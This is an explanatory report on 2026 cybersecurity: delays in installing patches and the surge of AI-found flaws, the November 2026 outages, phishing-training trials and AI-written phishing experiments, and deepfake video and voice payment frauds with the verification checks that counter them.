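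Technicians then install the update on a few test machines to see whether other programs still work. Whoever is responsible for the system approves the interruption, and the technicians wait for a maintenance window, an agreed period when the system may go offline, often at night or at a weekend. After the restart, someone checks that everything is running again.

In a hypothetical case, the inventory check for an update takes one day, testing takes three and approval takes two, but the next monthly installation window is on day 25. Installation takes an hour. The update therefore spends 19 of the 25 days waiting for the window. Using AI to cut testing to an hour would not bring installation forward, but a weekly window could bring it forward by more than two weeks.

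Some updates also pass through several companies. Google builds Android on Linux, a free operating system core maintained by volunteers and companies, so a Linux fix must go through Google's version before it reaches a phone. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked known flaws across versions of Android and found 188 cases in which a version was still unpatched when the flaw became public. In 106 of them, a patch arrived later, after a median of 20.9 days. The other 82 were still unpatched when the researchers checked, half of them after more than 86 days. The slowest stage was between Google's common version of the core and its own Pixel phones, and Pixel owners could not have avoided this delay by installing updates promptly.

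### Why a patch also helps attackers

A patch replaces faulty code with correct code. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. This has long been skilled and tedious work. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report from November that attackers now use language models and agentic frameworks to do it. Once they find the flaw, they can target any organisation that has not yet installed the patch.

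Clues to a flaw in open-source software may appear even before the flaw is announced, because developers make their repairs in public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose repairs were on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases the repair appeared before the flaw's official disclosure, and the median gap was 18 days. An attacker who watches the code can learn of the flaw during that gap, before most administrators have had any warning that they need to update.

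The problem predates AI: *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites research from 2006 which found that disclosing a flaw and releasing its patch both increase attacks in the short run. Keeping patches secret would be worse, since users would stay exposed to anyone who had found the flaw independently. The large number of patches released in the summer of 2026 did not immediately cause a surge in attacks.

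### How attack and repair times compare

Time to exploit is the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. The journalist Nicole Perlroth gave the most alarming recent figure, an average of minus seven days, in a post on X in November. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reproduces the post, which does not explain how the average was calculated.

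Patching can be worthwhile even when the average time from disclosure to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws ten days after disclosure and three flaws 50 days before it. The average is minus eight days, but an organisation that installs every patch within five days of disclosure is in time for seven of the ten. Whether people can patch fast enough therefore depends on how attack times and repair times are spread out.

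*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports such a spread, using public records of flaws. The table lists its results alongside Verizon's figure, as quoted by Tenable, for how long organisations take to finish a repair. All times are in days.

| Interval | Flaws counted | A quarter within | Half within | Three quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to first recorded attack | 2,389 attacked after disclosure | 27.6 | 298 | 1,316.8 |
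| Disclosure to public attack code | 1,337 with code after disclosure | 75.4 | 610 | 1,593 |
| Disclosure to first recorded patch | 365 patched after disclosure | 5.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 |
| Time for organisations to finish repairs (Verizon) | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Not given | 43 | Not given |

A typical organisation takes 43 days to install a patch, which is too late for the quarter of flaws that attackers used within four weeks, but more than eight months before they used the median flaw. If these records were accurate, meeting a three-day deadline would put patches in place before well over three quarters of the attacks that followed disclosure. In another 69 cases, about 3% of those with a clear order of events, the attack came before disclosure, so no patching deadline could have prevented it.

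The records probably make attackers look slower than they are, because most of the attack dates are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and the first real attack may have come much earlier. Intervals of several years can only come from old flaws, so the figures are also weak evidence about attackers who had AI agents in 2026. The patch dates show only when a repair first appeared in the records, often from a company that distributes someone else's software, and organisations still had to install it.

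Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Heaton (2026) reports in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* that the median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days. An attacker can therefore still find unpatched machines three years after a flaw is disclosed, and AI agents are good at finding such neglected systems.

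All these figures concern flaws that attackers used or were likely to use, but most flaws attract much less interest. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compared flaws in the products of several groups of firms. By 28 October 2026, fewer than 5% of the flaws in each group had public attack code. This is a reason to let most repairs wait, as CISA does, though attackers may also have private code.

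### The patch wave

On 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to fix old flaws that AI would uncover in all kinds of software. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* explains that software makers have put off repairs and redesigns for decades, leaving many hidden flaws. AI could help both attackers and defenders quickly find flaws that would once have taken years to uncover.

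Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that Mozilla had just fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that were found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An earlier Claude model had found 22. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026).

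That is an eightfold increase in flaws, but the work for Microsoft's customers did not grow as much, because one update can repair hundreds of flaws. Testing probably grows most, since a larger update changes more code and can break more things. An organisation that uses software from 200 makers also has more updates to install if each maker publishes more often.

The NCSC advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems first and then work inwards. It also told them to replace equipment that no longer receives updates. CISA had ordered federal agencies to do this for edge devices in February. In an interview described in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse argued that patching faster helps only up to a point, and that organisations should also have fewer systems on the internet.

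### Can AI write the repairs?

AI can shorten the first stage, in which the maker writes the patch. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems repaired many of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and found some real ones. Ordinary maintenance is harder than a contest in one respect, because a faulty repair can interrupt a business.

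The achievements of 2026 are much larger, but the evidence is clearest for finding flaws. Mozilla's 271 repairs show that a capable software maker can keep up with what an AI model finds, though the published count does not separate AI-written repairs from those by Mozilla's engineers. AI also helped find the PHP flaws, and in November the start-up Calif used it to help find a serious flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, who said AI was "not quite as good" at fixing problems as at exploiting them.

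Finding flaws faster without installing patches faster can leave customers worse off for a while. Each published patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, and customers who still take 43 days to install patches have more flaws open at once. One of the queueing models described earlier led to a similar conclusion, that AI has to speed up discovery and patching together. A patch that AI writes in minutes still needs the same tests, approval and maintenance window as any other.

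### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, several large American organisations had failures that they blamed on internal faults or maintenance. The table gives their explanations, mostly as Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported them.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Its explanation | Evidence that security patching was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer | None; the purpose of the fix is unknown |
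| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network; flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug | Unnamed sources, speaking of banks in general |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, app store and support services | An internal update | None |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | A named official |

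The official was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after staff had patched the PHP flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. This is the only one of the five cases in which a named official linked an outage to an urgent patch for a flaw found with AI. The NSA's explanation is compatible with Clayton's if its staff installed the patches during planned maintenance.

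The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that rushed repairs to flaws found by AI caused the week's outages. Stanciuc relays a newspaper report in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had made this claim. Microsoft's outage does not fit it well, because the company began installing its network fix in the summer and said that AI had not caused the failure.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them. This does not contradict Clayton, because pressure to update quickly can lead several organisations to make separate mistakes in the same week. Such mistakes can also coincide by chance, and nobody has published a count of how often these failures happen in a normal month.

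Clayton predicted further outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). Former security officials cited in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026) warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely if technicians are not careful. Testing and approval make patching slow, but they exist partly to prevent such failures.

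### Automatic updates

Automation can remove much of the delay in patching. Phones and browsers already install many updates automatically, and the NCSC advised organisations to switch on automatic updates wherever a supplier offers them without interrupting the service. Some suppliers offer hot-patching, which replaces faulty code while the program is running. This avoids the need for a restart, so organisations don't have to schedule a maintenance window or risk the system failing to come back up.

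Automatic updating also spreads faulty updates. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Attackers can also tamper with updates. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and customers who promptly installed the update also installed the code.

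Companies usually guard against a faulty update by releasing it in stages. Suppose a company with 10,000 computers updates 100 of them first, 1,000 more a day later and the rest the day after that. If the update crashes machines immediately, the company loses 100 computers instead of 10,000. However, the last 8,900 computers stay open to attack for two days longer, which is still within CISA's three-day deadline.

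Staged releases do not catch every fault. The defect in Microsoft's network fix stayed hidden for months, so a one- or two-day test would probably have missed it.

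## Training staff to spot phishing: the UC San Diego Health trial

Patching does not help when an email persuades an employee to type a password into a fake website. Many employers therefore train their staff to recognise phishing, usually with a compulsory annual online course and simulated attacks, in which the employer sends staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link in one sees a page explaining the mistake, a method called embedded training.

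*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The hospital had set up the experiment to improve its training, and the researchers analysed anonymised results for 19,789 employees. They concluded that neither method, as employers commonly use it, is likely to reduce the risk much.

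### Five groups and ten emails

The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950. The groups differed in what appeared after a click.

| Group | Page shown after a click | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An error message that did not mention phishing | No training |
| Generic static | General tips | 32.6% |
| Generic interactive | Questions about a sample phishing email | 15.6% |
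| Contextual static | Tips about the email the employee had clicked on | 24.2% |
| Contextual interactive | Questions about that email | 23.5% |

Between January and October 2023, employees received one fake email in each of eight months. The hospital used ten emails from a commercial library, sent them in varying orders and exempted them from its spam filters. A click counted as a failure, although some employees who clicked might have become suspicious before entering a password.

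On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the email and the month, training lowered the odds of failure by 9.5%. The trial was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the benefit is small.

The choice of email made far more difference than the training. An email asking recipients to reset their Outlook password got 1.8% of them to click, against 30.8% for one with news about the vacation policy. For the vacation email, the control group failed 31.0% of the time and the trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see failures fall by more than 90%, even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues think this may explain why some earlier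 studies, which had no control group, found large benefits from training.

Employees who had recently taken the annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Everyone had to take the course, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. But earlier research had found that people forget such lessons within months, so recent trainees should have had an advantage.

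### Why the training page did so little

Employees completed only 24% of the embedded training sessions. Depending on the group, 37% to 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds because the employee closed the page immediately, and more than three quarters lasted under a minute. Completion rates were about the same for first and later sessions, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

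Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had seen one without finishing it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. Each additional static session that an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failure. However, only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, so the static sessions may not have caused the increase.

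Embedded training also misses everyone who does not click. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the end of the trial 56% had done so at least once. Hundreds avoided seven phishing emails and then fell for the eighth.

### The chance that at least one person clicks

The earlier calculation for 1,000 employees is one case of a general formula. If n people receive an email and each independently has a probability p of clicking, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

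1 − (1 − p)^n.

The formula starts with the chance that nobody clicks. For the Outlook email, p was 0.0182, so each recipient had a 98.18% chance of not clicking. The chance that none of 100 recipients clicks is 0.9818^100, or about 16%, which leaves an 84% chance of at least one click.

The table gives results for other rates. The median failure rate for a simulation in the trial was 10%. Subtracting the average benefit of training gives 8.3%.

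| Failure rate | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82% (Outlook email) | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| 8.3% (median, with training) | 58% | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% (median) | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 30.8% (vacation email) | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Training still has some value for a large employer. Among 1,000 recipients, it would reduce expected clicks from 100 to 83, so the security team would have fewer accounts to check. But a criminal who needs only one login would almost certainly get a click either way.

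Failure rates elsewhere may be lower. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives Verizon's median click rate for simulated phishing emails as 1.4%. At that rate, an email sent to 100 people still has a 76% chance of getting at least one click.

Some people click more than others, but the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to click and that people's clicks are independent of one another. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from stable differences between people.

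Because some employees are more likely to click than others, repeated emails catch many of the same people, though this does not make a single email to the whole staff any safer. In the San Diego trial, the average failure rate works out at about 12.7% per email. If clicks had been independent, about two thirds of employees would have clicked at least once over the eight months, but 56% did.

Employees' clicks are also not independent if detecting one copy of the email protects other recipients. An employee who recognises the email can warn colleagues, and a filter that detects it can block every copy. The true chance of a click may then be much lower than the formula gives.

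### Experiments with AI-written emails

Ho and colleagues did not test emails written by AI, but several other experiments measured how many people clicked on links in them. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) and its successor, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), used small groups of volunteers. Heiding and Lermen recruited older people in California for *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). The largest test of personalised emails, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), took place at a German university.

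| Experiment | Participants | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Not tested | 11% | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 4.1% | 3.7% generic, 10.0% personalised | 24.2% personalised |

The 2024 experiment is the source of the claim that AI now phishes as well as human experts. Heiding and colleagues recruited people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and divided them at random into four groups. In the group not shown in the table, a person helped the AI, and 56% clicked. With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one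 for each recipient, so the result does not show that AI matches an expert who has researched each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rates from the same number of participants, so it is not a second confirmation.

In the study of older adults, 12 of the 108 volunteers clicked on at least one of the 268 emails sent. The study included no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether using AI made the emails more persuasive. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

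Czybik and colleagues provide better evidence about employees at work. Among people about whom the researchers had found public information, AI personalisation increased clicks by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers report that it almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison is not quite fair because the personalised emails went to people with public information, while most generic emails went to people without any. The lower estimate uses the roughly 600 people with public information who received generic emails. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six small groups and averaged about 6%.

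The experiment probably understates the threat in other respects. The researchers used modest AI models that ran on their own computer, and the university had warned staff to expect a phishing exercise. Staff also received regular awareness training, yet one in ten clicked on a personalised email.

The human expert was more persuasive than the AI but far slower, taking seven minutes to research and write each email, or 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. At that price, the AI's lower success rate matters little to a criminal who will accept anyone's login.

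More personal detail does not always help the attacker. Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information clicked on the AI's emails, about half the rate among those with the least. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge simulated emails containing different amounts of workplace detail. Each extra layer of detail made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and incorrect details made participants suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do.

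### Staff who report what they see

The best argument for involving employees is that one person who reports a suspicious email can protect many others. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees over 15 months at a large company which had added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes.

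The company could handle the reports because software checked them first. Its technicians had to judge only about 1.5 emails a day, although more than 21,000 employees had the reporting button. In the last five months, reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Employees kept reporting throughout the study, and they reported more often if they heard that an earlier report had been correct.

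AI could weaken this defence. If every employee receives a different email, a report about one of them may not help a filter recognise the rest. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people who did not intend to click were less likely to report an email, and more likely to delete it, the more personal it was. But attackers often reuse other details, and Czybik and colleagues noted that the sender names in their own campaign would have been enough to identify the emails.

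The same company's embedded training failed. Employees who saw a voluntary training page after a mistake clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for an equally large group who did not see one. In a questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, which may explain the result.

### Studies that found larger benefits

Training worked better in a field experiment with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry, reported in *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019). Giving people information and exposing them to a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share who later gave away their password. Combining the two did not reduce it further. The experiment counted disclosed passwords, which are closer to real harm than the clicks counted in San Diego.

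Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training, not all of them about phishing. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was about a third of that, and the margin of error included zero. An employee can therefore do well in a quiz about phishing and still click on a phishing link.

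According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's group, found that embedded training brought a small improvement, but that emails merely warning of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. The content of the training page can matter. Hydari and colleagues found that the tendency to click again largely disappeared when the page explained how to report a suspicious email, or how such emails play on emotions and mental shortcuts. Pages that marked the clues in the email slightly increased it.

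### Protection that does not rely on vigilance

According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filters block half of them before staff see them. The magazine calculated that, even with a 99.9% success rate, around 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through. At the trial's lowest failure rate, those emails would produce about 270 clicks a month.

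Ordinary filters may miss personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues exempted their server from the university's filter during delivery, but when they tested the filter on the emails, it flagged only one of 3,949. Language models may do better. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested one that detected 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, and a hospital could not use a filter that blocked even 1% of its legitimate mail.

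When a filter can't classify an email with confidence, it can add a warning instead of blocking the email. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees whose simulated emails carried a short warning clicked 1,427 times, while a group of the same size without warnings clicked 3,964 times. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better. But the company put warnings only on simulated emails, and people may pay less attention to them if they also appear on harmless messages.

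Other measures make a click less harmful. Ho and colleagues recommend physical devices for multifactor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Czybik and colleagues advise employers to give each account only the access its owner needs, and to divide the network so that an intruder cannot easily move through it.

Suppose, for illustration, that such technical measures make 19 out of 20 clicks harmless. With 50 recipients and a 10% click rate, the chance of at least one harmful click falls from 99.5% to 22%. The average training effect in San Diego would reduce it only to 98.7%. With 1,000 recipients, the chance is still over 99% even with the technical measures, so a large organisation also needs to detect stolen logins and limit the damage they cause.

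Payments still need a separate check for fraud. One of the older volunteers who clicked a phishing link in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

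## The Arup video-call fraud: recognising a person on a screen

In January 2024, an employee of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received an email about a secret transaction and was at first suspicious, as phishing training intends. A video meeting with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues then overcame the suspicion, and the firm's Hong Kong office lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The employee had tried to settle the doubt by checking faces and voices, which had long been a reasonable test.

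### One meeting and 15 transfers

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written answer to the city's legislature, gives the fullest official account. An email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the head office in Britain invited an Arup employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside their initial suspicions and later made the payments. Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’* that everyone else in the meeting was fake.

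The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving instructions for transfers and ended it in a hurry. The employee then received more instructions by instant message. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers, averaging more than HK$13 million each, to five local bank accounts. China Daily (2024) reported that the employee discovered the fraud only days later, when contacting head office. The money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January.

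A call to head office before any of the 15 payments would probably have exposed the fraud, as one eventually did. The government's answer does not mention a second approver, so it is unclear whether Arup required one.

### What police and Arup established

Arup confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The company also told the South China Morning Post that the criminals had not compromised its internal systems. The transfers and the loss are not in dispute.

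How the criminals faked the meeting is less certain. After investigating, police believed that the criminals had made it in advance from video clips and recordings of the CFO that anyone could download. If so, nobody else in the meeting could hear the employee or answer a question. Playing a prepared video is much easier than imitating several colleagues live, so the case is poor evidence that criminals could do the latter in early 2024. However, The Standard reports that the criminals also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, and those may have been live. The police had not solved the case by June 2024.

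A similar fraud that May suggests that a recording can hold someone's attention for nearly 30 minutes. An employee of a multinational trading company spent that long in a video conference with a fake CFO and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police again believed the criminal had altered public videos and played them during the call.

### How well people recognise fakes

In most experiments, participants judge whether a picture, recording or video is real, and someone who guesses is right about half the time. The largest meta-analysis, published by Diel and colleagues in 2024, pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, and the margin of error included 50%.

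Fake faces are especially hard to spot in still photographs. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found nine earlier studies that measured how well people detect them, and in many of these, untrained participants did little better than guessing. Video gives people more evidence, but not always enough to recognise a fake. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes a video experiment in which participants' accuracy was 57.6%. Some participants were offered money for correct answers and others read about the harm that deepfakes can do. Neither group did better, so carelessness does not seem to be the main problem.

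The most favourable recent result comes from *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), in which 195 people judged 780 videos between them, half of them fake, and were right 76% of the time. They still mistook 108 of the 390 deepfakes for real videos. They were also as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so an employee cannot rely on feeling sure.

The same participants called 82 of the 390 real videos (21%) fake. Suppose a finance department holds 1,000 genuine video calls a year and receives one fake. At these rates, staff would suspect about 210 of the genuine calls and still have a 28% chance of missing the fake one. Few employees would keep challenging their managers after a dozen mistakes.

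### How a work call differs from an experiment

Office workers would probably catch fewer than the 72% of deepfakes that participants caught in the 2026 experiment. Participants in an experiment know that some of the videos are fake, and they risk nothing by calling one a fake. An employee on a work call is thinking about the task, may never have seen a deepfake, and could offend a superior by voicing a doubt. Speaking up is even harder when several apparent colleagues all treat the meeting as normal. Poor picture quality can also hide flaws without raising suspicion, because people expect it on a video call.

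An employee may know how the CFO normally talks and what the CFO is working on, which is an advantage over participants in experiments, who often see strangers or politicians. The advantage is smaller in a large firm, where a finance clerk in Hong Kong may know the CFO in Britain mainly from the same public videos that the criminals used.

Deepfakes also improve, so experiments go out of date quickly. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) notes that a fake becomes much harder to detect when the artificial speech is subtle and closely matches the lips. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that highly realistic artificial voices remain particularly difficult to detect, which is a problem for anyone who takes instructions by telephone.

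### Detection software

Software can examine details that people miss, but its laboratory results are a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected material that had circulated on social media or been submitted by users to a detection service. Freely available detectors scored between 45% and 50% lower on this material than on older research collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match trained forensic analysts.

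A detector learns from the fakes in its training data, and a new generator may not leave the same traces. Video-call software also compresses the picture, which can erase those traces. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* points out that people and detectors tend to make different mistakes, so a company could still use a detector as one warning among several. But software raises false alarms too. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the invented finance department would get about 50 false warnings a year, compared with one actual deepfake.

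### A personal question at Ferrari

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari had received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then received a call in a good imitation of Vigna's voice. He noticed something slightly mechanical in it and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

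The executive became suspicious of the caller's voice and confirmed the suspicion by asking a question. A more convincing voice would not have made it easier to give an answer that only the real Vigna would know. Hong Kong police recommend a similar test, along with asking callers to turn their heads and watching for distortions. A recording would fail the head-turning test, but software that replaces a face live can follow the movement, and the distortions are likely to become rarer.

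Personal questions have limits as a company rule. Most employees share no private history with the chief executive, and a criminal who has read the executive's emails may know the answer. In a meeting like Arup's, where one person talks and then leaves abruptly, employees may have no chance to ask.

### A payment stopped after the employee was deceived

In one US case, a company kept its money even though nobody recognised the fake. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with a fraud that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. None of the allegations has been proven in court. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the group used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image and asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The fake chief executive then referred the employee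 to a lawyer at a large firm, whom the group also impersonated.

In October 2024 an employee at a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer after such an approach. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* that the indictment does not explain what made the department step in. A month later a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same method.

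The group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. ABC News lists six losses, which average about $5.3 million. If those are typical, the alleged $129 million came from about 24 companies, or at most roughly one in a hundred of those targeted. More companies paid if the six are among the largest losses, as they may be. Most approaches probably failed, but nobody has published how many employees recognised a fake or ignored the email, or how many payments a colleague stopped.

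### Three checks that work on a perfect fake

An out-of-band check at Arup would have meant calling the British office on a number already on file before making the first transfer. The criminals controlled the video meeting but not that phone line.

If a request needs two approvers, a criminal has to deceive both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one approver accepts 30% of fraudulent requests. If the second approver judges each request independently, both approve 9% of them. If the second approver accepts nine out of ten requests that a colleague has already signed, both approve 27%, which is only slightly less than with one approver. The second person therefore needs a separate task, such as confirming who owns the receiving account.

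A waiting period delays payments to accounts the company has not paid before. The Arup employee made all 15 transfers within a week, so a seven-day waiting period would have kept the first payment in the company's account until about the time of the last instruction. Someone would still have to detect the fraud during the delay. The employee might mention the deal to someone, or whoever reviews payments might notice that a finance office has ordered large payments to five new accounts.

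All three checks take time, so companies usually apply them only to large payments or new accounts. This is easier than screening every call for deepfakes, because a company knows which payments are large and which accounts are new.

### How criminals defeat the checks

Criminals often forbid the check. In the US case, prosecutors found a handwritten script for the fake lawyer's calls, which Brinsa quotes. The caller was to explain that the deal involved a listed company and that secrecy was a legal matter, and to mention insider trading. If an employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the confidentiality agreement, the caller was to answer "not yet". After that, consulting a colleague would have felt like a breach of the law and of the chief executive's trust.

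A company can reduce this pressure by making the check compulsory, so that an employee who calls back is following a rule instead of doubting the boss. Brinsa adds that the company must support an employee who delays a payment, even if the request turns out to be real.

An out-of-band check can fail unnoticed if the contact details are wrong. The fake lawyers generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms. An employee who searched for the name would have found a genuine person, and might then have called the number in the email, which led back to the criminals. Calling the law firm's published switchboard would have been safer. The company's own records can also be wrong if a criminal has already persuaded someone to change a supplier's telephone number.

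A check can also reach the wrong person. In February 2026 about €95 million left the Italian bank Fideuram, part of the Intesa Sanpaolo group, for accounts abroad. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) describes a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive and an AI imitation of a well-known business lawyer's voice. According to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman believed the request and told the finance department to arrange the transfers. Fideuram recovered part of the money, but €36 million was still missing in September.

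The real chairman had thus given the finance department the order and would have confirmed it to anyone who called. To stop the fraud, someone had to contact Intesa's chief executive, whose name the criminals had used in the original request. Rank made this harder, because a finance clerk can question a stranger's email more easily than a chairman's decision.

### Official losses from AI-enabled fraud

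The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to crimes related to AI. The FBI had no such label for 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare. In business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup fraud, criminals trick companies into making payments, sometimes through fake telephone calls and virtual meetings.

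| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses labelled as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and similar frauds | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The 1% figure for business email compromise is almost certainly too low. The FBI applies the AI label when a complaint refers to AI, and victims who never learn that a voice was cloned have no reason to mention it. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI was involved. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise carried the label. The average loss in those 135 was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category, perhaps because companies investigate large losses more thoroughly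 and so are more likely to discover the AI.

The US indictment gives a rough check on the FBI's figure. If the alleged $129 million was spread evenly over the 20 months, about $77 million of it fell in 2025, more than twice what the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise that year. Some victims were outside the United States and may have reported their losses elsewhere, or not at all.

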